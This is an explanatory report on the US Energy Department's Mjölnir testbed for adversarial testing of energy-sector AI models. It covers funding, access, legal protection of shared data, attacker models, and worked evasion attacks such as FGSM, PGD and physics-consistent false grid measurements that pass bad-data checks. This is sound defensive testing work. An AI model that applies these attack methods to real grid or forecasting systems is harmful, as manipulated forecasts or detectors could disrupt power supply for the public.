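# The Mjölnir AI Testbed for Energy-Sector Models

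## What the Mjölnir testbed is and how it came about

The Mjölnir AI Testbed is a US government platform for finding weaknesses in the AI models that energy companies use or plan to use. The Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced it on 14 April 2026. Users upload a model and run adversarial tests on it, deliberately trying to make it fail or reveal information. The name comes from the hammer of the Norse god Thor, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

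Most of what is public about the platform comes from one short blog post, the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). It lists the intended users as electric utilities, grid operators, energy technology vendors, AI providers, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". The testbed is for models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. In July 2026 the Department added Stormbreaker, an extension for large language models and AI agents, which it announced in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

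A user gets three kinds of result from Mjölnir:

- how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely
- how likely it is to expose sensitive or proprietary data
- how it performs when failures or compromises occur

The Department of Energy adds that these results allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, so a utility choosing between models can learn which is most robust and by how much. It presents the platform as a way to help decide where and how to use AI in critical systems. The announcement does not require utilities to test models there, and it does not give tested models any official approval.

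CESER is a small office that coordinates the protection of the energy sector for the federal government and handles energy emergencies, from hurricanes to cyberattacks. It also funds research into defensive technology, much of it at the national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains its budget request to Congress, lists 58 full-time federal posts at CESER's headquarters and nine more that CESER pays for at a laboratory other than Livermore. Livermore, in California, is best known for designing nuclear weapons and for its supercomputers. It also does cybersecurity and emergency-response work for CESER and receives more of the office's money than the Idaho, Oak Ridge or Pacific Northwest laboratories.

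### What the models do, and why they can be attacked

Utilities and grid operators use AI models mainly to predict and to classify. A load-forecasting model uses the weather, the calendar and recent demand to predict how much electricity customers will use, so that operators can schedule enough generation. A fault detector uses measurements from lines and substations to flag short circuits and failing equipment. A stability-assessment model estimates whether the grid, in its present state, would survive the sudden loss of a line or a power station. Full simulation can also determine this, but it takes longer.

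Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* (2026) describes a model for planning how the grid should expand, which is work done over months and years. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that federal money also supports AI for interconnection studies, the checks engineers make before a new power plant or large customer joins the grid, and for helping operators in real time.

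A mistake by one of these models can cost money or, if operators rely on it at a bad moment, cut off supply. Ordinary software security, which aims to keep intruders out and fix errors in code, gives only partial protection because nobody writes a machine-learning model's rules line by line. Instead, training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers in past data. The model may be very accurate on inputs that resemble this data, but training does not ensure correct answers on others, and some inputs that produce wrong answers can be very close to ordinary ones. An attacker who finds such an input may be able to cause a mistake without a password or a software bug.

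In a hypothetical attack, someone breaks into the outside weather service that supplies temperatures to a utility's load forecaster. The attacker shifts the readings at several stations by about a degree, in a pattern chosen to lower the forecast. The utility's own servers are fully patched and its code runs as intended, but the forecast still comes out too low, and operators schedule too little generation for the evening.

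In this attack, called evasion, the attacker alters the inputs of a finished model. Attackers can also tamper with the data from which a model learns, which is known as poisoning. In membership inference, someone authorised to query a model may be able to work out from its answers whether a particular record, such as one household's meter readings, was in the training data, even without access to the database that holds the records. The Department said it built Mjölnir because adversaries can attack a model to manipulate its behaviour or extract private information.

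### Clean accuracy and robustness

Developers usually judge a model by its clean accuracy, which is how often it is right on unaltered inputs. Robustness is how well the model keeps performing under a specified attack. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In another invented example, a utility choosing between two fault detectors tries both on the same 1,000 recordings from its lines. Detector A classifies 970 correctly and detector B 940. The testers then let an attacker change every measurement by up to 2 per cent. Detector A now gets 610 right and detector B 850.

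| Invented example | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on unaltered recordings | 97% | 94% |
| Right when the attacker may change readings by up to 2% | 61% | 85% |

Detector A is 3 percentage points more accurate than B on clean data, but B is 24 points more accurate under attack. The utility's choice should depend on whether anyone could plausibly alter the measurements. If the measurements travel over a well-protected link inside a substation, A may be the better purchase.

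Research on adversarial attacks usually defines clean accuracy as the share of test cases in which *f(x) = y*, where *f* is the model, *x* is an input and *y* is the right answer. Robust accuracy is the share in which *f(x + δ) = y* for every change *δ* that the test allows. The largest allowed change is the perturbation limit, 2 per cent in the example. Robust accuracy depends on that limit, so a robustness figure means little without it. At 0.5 per cent, detector A might still have scored higher. For a load forecaster, which outputs a quantity instead of a category, testers would compare the size of the error before and after the attack.

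The Department has not said whether Mjölnir calculates robustness this way, but its promise to show "by what margin" one model is more robust than another implies some kind of numerical score.

### From a budget line to a platform

In April 2024, two years before the launch, CESER released an assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure. MeriTalk's *DoE Unveils Risks for AI Use in Energy Sectors* lists the assessment's four categories of risk: unintentional failures of AI, adversarial attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. Mjölnir most obviously addresses adversarial attacks against AI.

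A testbed appeared in CESER's plans in June 2025, in the budget request for fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, CESER proposed a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems, or AI-FORTS. The programme would include "a dedicated AI testbed" to assess the security of AI deployments and identify vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. The testbed was one item in a $21.5 million request for research on cybersecurity tools and had no budget line of its own.

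That request came in a year when the administration wanted to cut CESER from $200 million to $150 million and end its $15.5 million a year for university research and cybersecurity centres. CESER described the change as a shift from traditional cybersecurity research towards AI and towards keeping energy systems running during an attack. Congress rejected most of the overall cut and gave the office $190 million. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The Mjölnir announcement followed less than three months later, which is little time to build such a platform, so the work probably began with earlier funding.

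There is good evidence that Mjölnir is the testbed CESER proposed in 2025, although the Department of Energy has not explicitly said so. The Department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which covers spending on department-wide themes, includes "continuing to invest in the AI testbed" in its plan for AI-FORTS. The Department also describes Stormbreaker as building on Mjölnir, and sends organisations interested in Stormbreaker to the AI-FORTS email address.

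In the FY 2027 request, CESER moves from one testbed to several, asking for money to develop "cybersecurity AI testbeds" further and to bring in more industry users. The President submitted the request on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, so CESER was already seeking more users eleven days before the public announcement. It is unknown how many companies had used the testbeds by then.

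### Where it sits in AI-FORTS

AI-FORTS now has three pillars, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out as follows:

- **Secure From AI** covers defence against attackers who use AI, including methods for evaluating and stress-testing what such attackers could do.
- **Secure With AI** covers AI as a defensive tool, for example to detect intrusions or to help staff respond to an incident.
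- **Secure AI** covers the protection of the AI that operates, controls or defends energy systems.

Mjölnir fits the last of these most closely, although the Department's page on the pillars does not mention it by name. In Mjölnir, AI is the target of attack, whereas another project in the programme, at Sandia National Laboratories, uses language models to help utility operators detect cyber threats and locate their source, as the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) explains.

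Protecting AI models has become a more prominent part of the programme since 2025. The Department of Energy first worded the three goals as securing the energy sector "for AI", "with AI" and "from AI". The first could as easily refer to reliable power for data centres as to the safety of a forecasting model. CESER's list of the programme's tasks that year included defensive tools, active defence against cyberattacks, and countering attackers' use of AI. It did not include protecting the energy sector's own models, although the same document mentioned the testbed elsewhere. A year later, the Department of Energy included the security of "AI-based systems used in U.S. energy systems" among the programme's main tasks.

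### The Genesis Mission

The Department also ties Mjölnir to the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order directs the Department to build a shared AI platform from federal scientific data, supercomputers and the capabilities of the national laboratories. The Crosscuts document misdates the order to November 2026, seven months after the budget request. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, described the mission as eight months old in July 2026.

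Mjölnir's connection to the Genesis Mission seems to be more about policy than funding. The Department of Energy wrote in its announcement that Mjölnir advances the mission, and mentioned $293 million in competitive funding for 26 science and technology challenges, one of which concerns the cybersecurity of AI-driven tools. It did not say that any of this money went to the testbed. The FY 2027 budget request also suggests this, since it includes $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to pay for supercomputers and the Genesis Mission, while CESER's AI funding would fall.

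### The money

The budget documents give several figures related to the testbed, but none is the testbed's own budget. The first, second and last rows below come from the Department of Energy's Crosscuts document and CESER's FY 2027 request. The Livermore figures come from the site-by-site table in the CESER request.

| $ million | FY 2025 enacted | FY 2026 enacted | FY 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
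| CESER, total | 200.0 | 190.0 | 160.2 |
| CESER, AI and machine learning | 33.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| CESER funds to Livermore, total | 42.8 | 22.8 | 26.1 |
| Part of the Livermore funds for risk-management tools and technologies | 33.7 | 14.5 | 18.1 |
| Whole Department, AI and machine learning | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

The closest figure to a budget for the testbed is the $17.8 million that CESER wants for its AI line in FY 2027. The Department discusses the testbed under that line, so CESER probably wants to spend no more than that on it. The amount must be a good deal smaller, because the line also has to cover the rest of AI-FORTS, including work at other laboratories.

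CESER calls AI-FORTS a priority, and the Department wrote that the programme would continue at a "slightly" lower level than in FY 2025. Yet the AI line in the Department's table falls by 47 per cent over those two years. Both can be true only if AI-FORTS is just part of that line and other AI work takes nearly all of the cut. The Department's total AI spending would more than double over the same period, entirely because of the new AI and quantum office.

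The Livermore figures are a poorer guide because they include preparedness work and emergency response. Even the part for tools and technologies was larger in FY 2025 than CESER's entire AI line, so much of it must have paid for something other than AI. In the FY 2027 request, Livermore's total rises by 15 per cent while CESER's AI line falls by 30 per cent.

The House bill would give CESER $190 million, the same as in FY 2026 and about $30 million more than the administration requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Summary FY27*. The committee approved the bill, as it reported in *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*. House leaders were arranging a floor debate in late June, but by 27 July negotiations on the full-year bills had stalled, as Picon (2026) reported in *Energy,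 enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*.

FY 2027 began on 1 October before Congress had agreed on funding. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy and water bill, calling the release an important part of completing the year's appropriations, so the House and Senate still had to agree on a final version. Even a final total of $190 million would not determine how much CESER spends on AI or how much of that goes to Mjölnir.

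### What is not public

The Department has described the testbed's purpose in much more detail than its workings. Its posts on Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, and FedScoop's report on the launch, do not list the attacks Mjölnir can run. This is the most serious gap for anyone trying to interpret a result, since robustness to one attack is weak evidence of robustness to another. The posts and the report also omit the perturbation limits and the scoring method. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether a difference between two models' scores reflects a realistic threat or an easy test.

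The third kind of result, "failures or compromises", is the least clear. The Department gives no example, and the phrase might mean a broken sensor, a hijacked data feed, damage to the model itself or all of these.

There are no published user figures or named customers. The Department has not said what using Mjölnir costs, if anything, or what makes an organisation "qualified". The terms of access and confidentiality are also unclear. The Department has published no test results, even anonymised ones, so there is no public evidence yet of how often Mjölnir finds weaknesses that developers' own tests missed.

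## Choosing a model, arranging access and defining the attacker

A utility that runs many AI models probably has the staff to test only a few. To decide which to test first, it can ask what each model's output controls, who can influence its inputs, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

The output matters most because it determines how much harm a wrong answer can do. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report on electricity transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) argue that high-consequence uses such as autonomous grid protection may need fallback systems and manual control, while low-consequence uses such as customer energy reports can tolerate more automation.

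The table below applies the three questions to hypothetical models. The fault classifier runs inside a relay, a device that monitors a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault.

| Invented model | What its output controls | Who can influence its inputs | Does a person check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay fault classifier | Whether a breaker opens, within a fraction of a second | Someone inside the substation or its network | No |
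| Day-ahead load forecaster | How much generation operators schedule for tomorrow | An outside weather service, or anyone who breaks into it | Yes, a planner reviews the forecast |
| Customer-service chatbot | What a customer reads about bills and tariffs | Any customer | No |

It is better to rank the models by output first, and use the other two answers to choose between models with similar outputs. This puts the relay classifier first, the forecaster second and the chatbot third. Scoring each answer from 1 to 3 and adding up the scores works less well. The relay classifier might get 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, the forecaster 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the chatbot 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which would rank the chatbot equal to a model that can disconnect a power line.

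The order could change if the models are used differently. The classifier belongs below the forecaster if engineers use it only to label recordings after a fault. If the chatbot can open customer accounts or arrange disconnections, it ranks higher, though Mjölnir may still be the wrong place to test it because customer service seems to fall outside the platform's stated scope. Stormbreaker accepts language models, but for power systems and operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

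The model at the top of the list may also be the hardest to upload. Stewart and colleagues describe utilities building their own AI, buying a model, buying a tool with models inside it, or installing devices that contain AI. A utility that builds its own forecaster has the model file, but one that buys a relay containing AI may not. Smaller utilities may also struggle to get the file from a supplier, since Stewart and colleagues say they often lack the bargaining power to have a product adjusted.

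### Getting access

Utilities, vendors and researchers are eligible to use Mjölnir, but the Department of Energy has not published an application process or a contact address for it. The sensible place to ask is AI-FORTS@doe.gov, the department's general address for AI-FORTS, which it also uses for Stormbreaker.

According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, some of the Department's other AI testbeds are available for open research through the laboratory that hosts them, and others only through joint research with agencies, universities or companies. The Department also runs separate systems for open science, controlled unclassified information and classified data. It has not said which kind Mjölnir uses, so a utility should find out before sending anything sensitive.

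### What to settle before uploading

A utility should get answers in writing on at least these points:

- Does the utility have the right to upload the model? A vendor's licence may forbid copying the model to a third party or attacking it. JD Supra's *AI Testing*, a legal commentary from 2024, advises users to check their contracts for restrictions on testing software.
- Does the model contain customer data? Support vector machines, which Stewart and colleagues include among the common techniques in grid applications, keep some of their training examples inside the finished model. The test also needs inputs, and real ones may include household meter readings.
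- What do the files reveal about the grid? Recordings used to test a fault classifier could show where equipment is and how its protection behaves.
- Who will see the results? A list of successful attacks would help a real attacker. The utility needs to know whether Livermore, CESER, the vendor or other users can read it, and whether the Department may publish any of it.
- When will Livermore delete the files? The answer should cover the model, the test data, the altered inputs, the results and any backups.

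### Legal protection for what a utility shares

Federal law gives sensitive grid information some protection if it is designated critical electric infrastructure information, or CEII. The designation exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, and from state and local disclosure laws. *Critical electric infrastructure information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the Department's procedures. FindLaw lists the rule as in force on 2 January 2025, and a utility should check for later changes.

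CEII concerns the bulk-power system, which includes the transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not local distribution. It covers information about systems and assets whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Details of a classifier that protects a major transmission line might therefore qualify, but details of a billing chatbot would not. The *Electronic CEII Request Form* from FERC, the federal regulator of interstate transmission, describes CEII as "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information". A report on the classifier's weaknesses seems to fit that description.

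The submitter must request the protection, mark the sensitive material, separate it from the rest where feasible and usually supply a redacted public version. The Department keeps the information non-public while it considers the request. For electronic files, the rule allows the submitter to put the mark in the file name or transfer the files to a secure system under a non-disclosure agreement, which would suit an uploaded model. Under the rule, requests go to a coordinator in the Office of Electricity, not to CESER. The Department of Energy (2020) allows staff of national laboratories to submit the request form, so Livermore might be able to submit it for a user.

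Test results may need a separate request for designation. The rule has one procedure for information that outsiders submit and another for information that the Department or its contractors generate. If a utility uses Livermore's computers to run an attack, the results could arguably fall under either, so the agreement should specify who will request the designation.

Even with the designation, a utility does not fully control who sees its information. The Department may share CEII with other federal agencies and with outside organisations that sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that the release is in the national security interest. It normally gives the submitter at least ten business days' notice, but it can skip this in an emergency, and it makes the final decision. The designation lasts five years unless the Department removes or renews it. Employees and contractors who knowingly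 disclose CEII without permission face disciplinary action.

If the Department refuses the designation, a voluntary submitter can ask it to return or destroy the information, and the Department will try to remove every copy, subject to federal record-keeping law. The rule contains no similar right for information that receives the designation, so a utility that wants its model deleted after the test needs a separate promise.

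A vendor's model may count as confidential business information, which the rule defines as commercial or financial information that its owner customarily and actually keeps private. The rule covers such information only when it is submitted as part of a CEII claim. The Department does not decide whether the label is justified until someone files a valid request for the records. The Freedom of Information Act also has exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy, which may protect other models and household data. These protections limit what the government discloses, but the utility must still meet its contract with the vendor and its duties to customers.

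### Other places to test

A utility that cannot accept these terms can test on its own machines with Dioptra, free software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model can stay on those machines, which is the best reason to choose Dioptra for a licensed model or one that contains customer data. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design in which testers can swap the dataset, model, attack or defence while keeping the other parts fixed.

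NIST's project page, *Dioptra*, suggests using the software during development, when buying a model and in audits. Dioptra records the history of each experiment and saves snapshots so that others can repeat it. The utility has to supply the computers and staff, and probably has to adapt the attacks to energy data. Release 1.1.0 requires users to log in, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon", so teams that share an installation should restrict access by other means. Mjölnir should need less work from the user, since Livermore runs the platform and built it for energy models.

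Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Lantern lets a user craft a single attack by hand. The user picks a model, an input and an attack, adjusts the settings, and sees the altered input and the model's answer side by side. Young, Brogan and colleagues (*Lantern*, 2025) built it on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks. In one demonstration, the attacker tries to make a classifier mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper.

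Young and colleagues argue that the usual large-scale tests, which attack thousands of inputs and report a success rate, are unrealistic because a real attacker chooses one target and tailors the attack to it. This objection also applies to load forecasting. A forecasting model might withstand attack on 360 days of the year and still fail on the hottest evening, which is the one an attacker would pick. Lantern is therefore a useful complement to a large-scale test, but a poor way to compare two models, because the outcome depends on the user's skill. Both of its published demonstrations use images, so it would suit a model that inspects photographs of power lines better than one that reads meter data.

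The Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems (ARIES) Cyber Range, at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, puts AI models in an emulated energy system. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes an isolated environment for attacking AI models, on a platform that can also connect to real devices. The connection to real devices is a strong advantage for the relay classifier, because testers could see whether a wrong answer disconnects equipment.

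CESER already funds work there. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes a project led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to detect and counter attacks on groups of small energy resources, such as solar installations. NLR attacks the project's AI models to find weaknesses. Utilities and grid operators can work with NLR, which publishes a named contact, but they should expect to do joint research rather than simply upload a model. Idaho National Laboratory has a dedicated test grid for full-scale tests at up to 138 kilovolts.

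### Defining the attacker

A test's result applies only to the kind of attacker that the testers simulate, so before they begin they should write an attacker model stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provides the standard vocabulary. Its current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks and defences but does not prescribe a test.

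The attacker model starts with a goal. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three:

- availability breakdown, which stops people getting timely and reliable service from the model
- integrity violation, which makes the model produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker
- privacy compromise, which leaks information about the training data or the model itself

A test needs a specific attack goal, such as "make the forecast for the evening peak at least 5 per cent too low". Otherwise nobody can tell whether the attack succeeded.

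The next step is to define how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's design and any defences. In a black-box test, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to send it inputs and see the answers. In a grey-box test, the attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the model's design but not its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), or might have data similar to the training data.

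White-box tests show how a model performs in the worst case, which matters because details of the model can leak through a former employee or a breach at the vendor. Black-box tests better reflect what an outsider could do. Uploading a complete model file to Mjölnir gives the platform enough to run many white-box attacks, but the Department has not said whether the platform runs them.

An attacker may know a great deal about a model and still be unable to change its inputs, so access is separate from knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, model parameters, inputs after deployment and source code, along with the ability to query the model. They also list "label limit", which describes an attacker who can alter training examples but not their labels. Evasion requires control over inputs, while many privacy attacks require only queries.

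The perturbation limit has to come from the equipment and the checks around it. For the invented load forecaster, the complete attacker model might be:

- Goal: make tomorrow's evening forecast at least 5 per cent too low.
- Knowledge: the model's design and several years of similar weather and demand data, but not its parameters. This makes it a grey-box test.
- Access: temperatures from four of the ten weather stations that the model uses, but not the utility's own demand records.
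- Perturbation limit: 2 °C per reading, because the utility rejects readings that differ by more than this from those of a second weather provider.

The change *δᵢ* to each input *i* that the attacker can reach must satisfy |*δᵢ*| ≤ 2 °C, and *δᵢ* = 0 for all other inputs. If each station supplies 24 hourly temperatures, the attacker controls 96 of the 240. The testers may also need to limit how fast the temperature changes, or the attack could produce afternoon temperatures that jump up and down by several degrees every hour. For the relay classifier, altered currents and voltages would have to remain consistent with the physics of the line, or other equipment might expose the attack.

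Utilities may eventually get help with this work. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes an AI-FORTS project called STAISYS, which will develop realistic threat models and test environments for AI in energy systems.

An unrealistically weak or strong attacker can make a result useless. Suppose the utility is choosing between two load forecasters and tests both against three attackers. The invented figures show how far each attacker can push the evening forecast below its normal value.

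| Invented attacker | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| One station, up to 0.1 °C | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Four stations, up to 2 °C | 2% | 7% |
| All ten stations, up to 15 °C | 34% | 36% |

Both models look safe against the weakest attacker, so the utility might buy B because it is cheaper. Both look unusable against the strongest, so the utility might reject a good model because of an attack that the utility's existing weather check would stop. Only A stays within the 5 per cent limit against the realistic attacker.

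Overestimating an attacker's knowledge usually distorts a test less than overestimating their access. If A withstands a thorough white-box attack on four stations, it should also withstand a less informed attacker with the same access. If it fails, the testers can repeat the test with a grey-box attacker to see whether the failure depends on knowledge that an outsider is unlikely to have.

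## Testing whether altered inputs make a model wrong

Once testers have defined the attacker, an evasion test becomes a search. They take an input and look for the change, within the perturbation limit, that raises the model's error the most. The size of that error is the result of the test. As a formula, the testers want

max *L(x + δ)*, subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *εᵢ* for every input *i*

As before, *x* is the original input and *δ* is the change to it. The perturbation limit for input *i* is *εᵢ*, which is zero if the attacker cannot reach that input. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. *L* also depends on the right answer and the model's parameters, which stay fixed during the test. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a more general version of this formula to study attacks and defences together.

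### Why random noise is a poor test

Suppose a forecasting model predicts load in megawatts as 300 + 8*t* + 0.6*y*, where *t* is the temperature in °C and *y* is yesterday's load in MW. At 30 °C, after a day at 900 MW, it predicts 300 + 240 + 540 = 1,080 MW. Assume this forecast is exactly right and an attacker can shift *t* by up to 1 °C and *y* by up to 10 MW in either direction.

The temperature change can move the forecast by 8 MW and the load change by 6 MW. In the worst attack, both changes move the forecast in the same direction, making it 14 MW too high or too low.

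Testers who add random noise to the inputs will get a much smaller figure. If the two errors are independent and every value within the limits is equally likely, the variance of the forecast error is 8²/3 + 6²/3 = 33.3, and the standard deviation is about 5.8 MW. Fewer than one trial in 190 gives an error above 13 MW. Adding random noise is a reasonable way to study ordinary sensor errors, but it understates the risk from an attacker, who chooses the errors so that they add up.

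The gap grows with the number of inputs. If each of *n* inputs can move a linear forecast by up to *c*, the worst error is *nc*, which is √(3*n*) times the standard deviation under random noise, *c*√(*n*/3). The attacker in the previous section's invented example controlled 96 hourly temperatures, for which the ratio would be about 17.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same reasoning to explain why image classifiers are easy to fool. An image has many pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. When they attacked a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

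A utility cannot always protect a forecasting model by removing the inputs that an attacker might reach, because removing them may make its forecasts less accurate. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), a study of load in California, adding weather data cut one model's average day-ahead error from 7.31 to 3.68 per cent. Attacks on inputs can also shift the electricity-price forecasts that industrial users rely on to schedule their consumption, according to *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026).

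### One step or many

In the example, anyone can read the effect of each input from the formula. A neural network has no such simple formula, but a computer can calculate how its loss responds to a small change in each input. These slopes make up the gradient, written ∇*L*. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

*δᵢ* = *εᵢ* · sign(∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*)

The term ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ* is the slope of the loss for input *i*. Its sign is +1 if raising the input increases the loss, −1 if lowering it does, and 0 if the slope is zero. FGSM therefore moves each input by its full limit in the more harmful direction. The original method uses one limit for all inputs, but a load forecaster needs separate limits because its inputs have different units.

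If the goal is to make the invented forecast too high, FGSM adds 1 °C and 10 MW and finds the full 14 MW error. It always finds the worst case for a linear model like this one, provided the testers choose a suitable loss. If they use the squared error and the forecast starts out exactly right, every slope is zero and FGSM changes nothing. They can avoid this by using a loss that measures the attacker's goal, such as the amount by which the forecast is too high.

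FGSM can fail when the model's response is curved. Suppose that on mild days another invented forecaster predicts 900 + 20(*t* − 18)² MW at a temperature of *t* °C, because people use heating below 18 °C and cooling above it. At 18.5 °C it predicts 905 MW. An attacker who can shift the temperature by 1 °C wants the lowest possible forecast.

| Invented test | Altered temperature | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
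| No attack | 18.5 °C | 905 MW |
| FGSM, one step of 1 °C | 17.5 °C | 905 MW |
| Repeated steps of 0.25 °C | 18.25 °C, then 18 °C | 901.25 MW, then 900 MW |

FGSM goes past the lowest point and up the other side, so the testers would wrongly conclude that the attacker can do nothing. Smaller steps find the 5 MW error. The repeated method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[*x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾))]

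In this formula, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the altered input after *k* steps and *α* is the step size. If a step takes an input outside its limit, Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value. Testers often run PGD several times from random starting points, because a single run may miss the largest error.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find much worse errors. They acknowledged that isolated worse cases could exist. A PGD result therefore shows that an error of a certain size is possible, but not that it is the largest possible.

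The attack settings can change the result considerably. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a neural-network forecaster on several datasets, including one customer's hourly electricity use. Attacks that calculated no gradients caused at least 33 per cent more error than PGD with a small step size. Testers should report the step size, the number of steps and the number of starting points with any PGD result, because a weak attack can inflate a robustness score by more than 10 percentage points (*Auto-ART*, 2026).

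### Grid measurements must agree with each other

Grid measurements depend on each other, unlike the pixels in an image, which someone attacking an image classifier can alter separately as long as the image still looks normal. The power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out, and voltages and currents must fit the physics of the lines. Control centres use these relationships to find faulty readings. Their software works out the state of the grid that best fits all the measurements, then raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, known as the residual, is too large.

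In another invented example, line A carries 100 MW into a substation, and lines B and C carry 60 MW and 40 MW out. The attacker may change any reading they control by up to 2 per cent, which is 1.2 MW on line B and 0.8 MW on line C. If we ignore losses and meter errors, the changes must satisfy *δ*(A) = *δ*(B) + *δ*(C), or the bad-data check will reject the readings.

| Readings the attacker controls | Largest change to B that passes the check |
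|---|---|
| B only | 0 MW |
| B and C | 0.8 MW |
| A and B | 1.2 MW |

A test designed for images would allow a change of 1.2 MW in every row.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) compares FGSM on an image classifier with FGSM on a model that detects falsified grid measurements. The image classifier was quickly fooled as the attack got stronger, though the pictures changed only slightly. The attack rarely succeeded on grid data, and the residual crossed the alarm threshold before the success rate became high.

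Grid models are still vulnerable, because an attacker can take the physics into account. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe attacks that adjust false measurements, which already pass the bad-data check, to fool the AI detector as well. These adjustments make an attack more likely to escape detection but usually reduce its effect on the grid. Testers should measure both, because an attack that fools the detector every time may matter little if the false data no longer mislead operators.

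An image-style test can therefore overstate the risk by counting mistakes on readings that the bad-data check would have rejected. It can also understate the risk, because FGSM may fail where an attack that accounts for the physics would succeed.

Testers can improve the search by constraining it with the physical laws and the alarm threshold as well as the perturbation limit. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes studies that write power balance, equipment limits and bad-data checks as equations and inequalities that the altered inputs must satisfy. It cites evidence that these constraints can improve the robustness of a model that assesses grid security.

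Weather readings do not have to satisfy a power balance, so a load forecaster needs a different check. Anand and Pappas let the attacker make any change that does not raise an anomaly detector's alarm rate above its normal false-alarm rate. They argue that real attackers usually worry more about detection than about a fixed limit. This is a good approach if the utility runs such a detector, but the result applies only to that detector and its settings. If staff raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the attacker can make larger changes.

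The Department of Energy has not said whether Mjölnir lets users add physical constraints or their own bad-data checks. A utility testing a model that uses grid measurements should ask about this before relying on a result.

### A test on voltage stability

In *QSTAformer* (December 2025), Li, Ma and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether voltages will recover in the first few seconds after a disturbance. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, with a quantum circuit added to one layer. The researchers simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer.

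They used the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard simulated grid with 39 connection points, 10 generators and 46 lines. The attacks altered voltage measurements by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 per unit (1, 3 or 5 per cent of the nominal voltage). Li and colleagues consider these changes typical of measurement errors. The largest seems too big to be typical, since the IEEE standard for these instruments generally allows an error of only 1 per cent in steady conditions.

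The study used PGD, MI-FGSM and Carlini & Wagner, each as both a white-box and a grey-box attack. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM but keeps some of the direction of earlier steps, which makes the search steadier. Carlini & Wagner searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a mistake.

| Model and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, unaltered inputs | About 99.9% |
| Original model, strong grey-box Carlini & Wagner attack | About 20% |
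| Original model, strong PGD or MI-FGSM attack | Near-total failure |
| After adversarial training, average under the three attacks | 95.4% |

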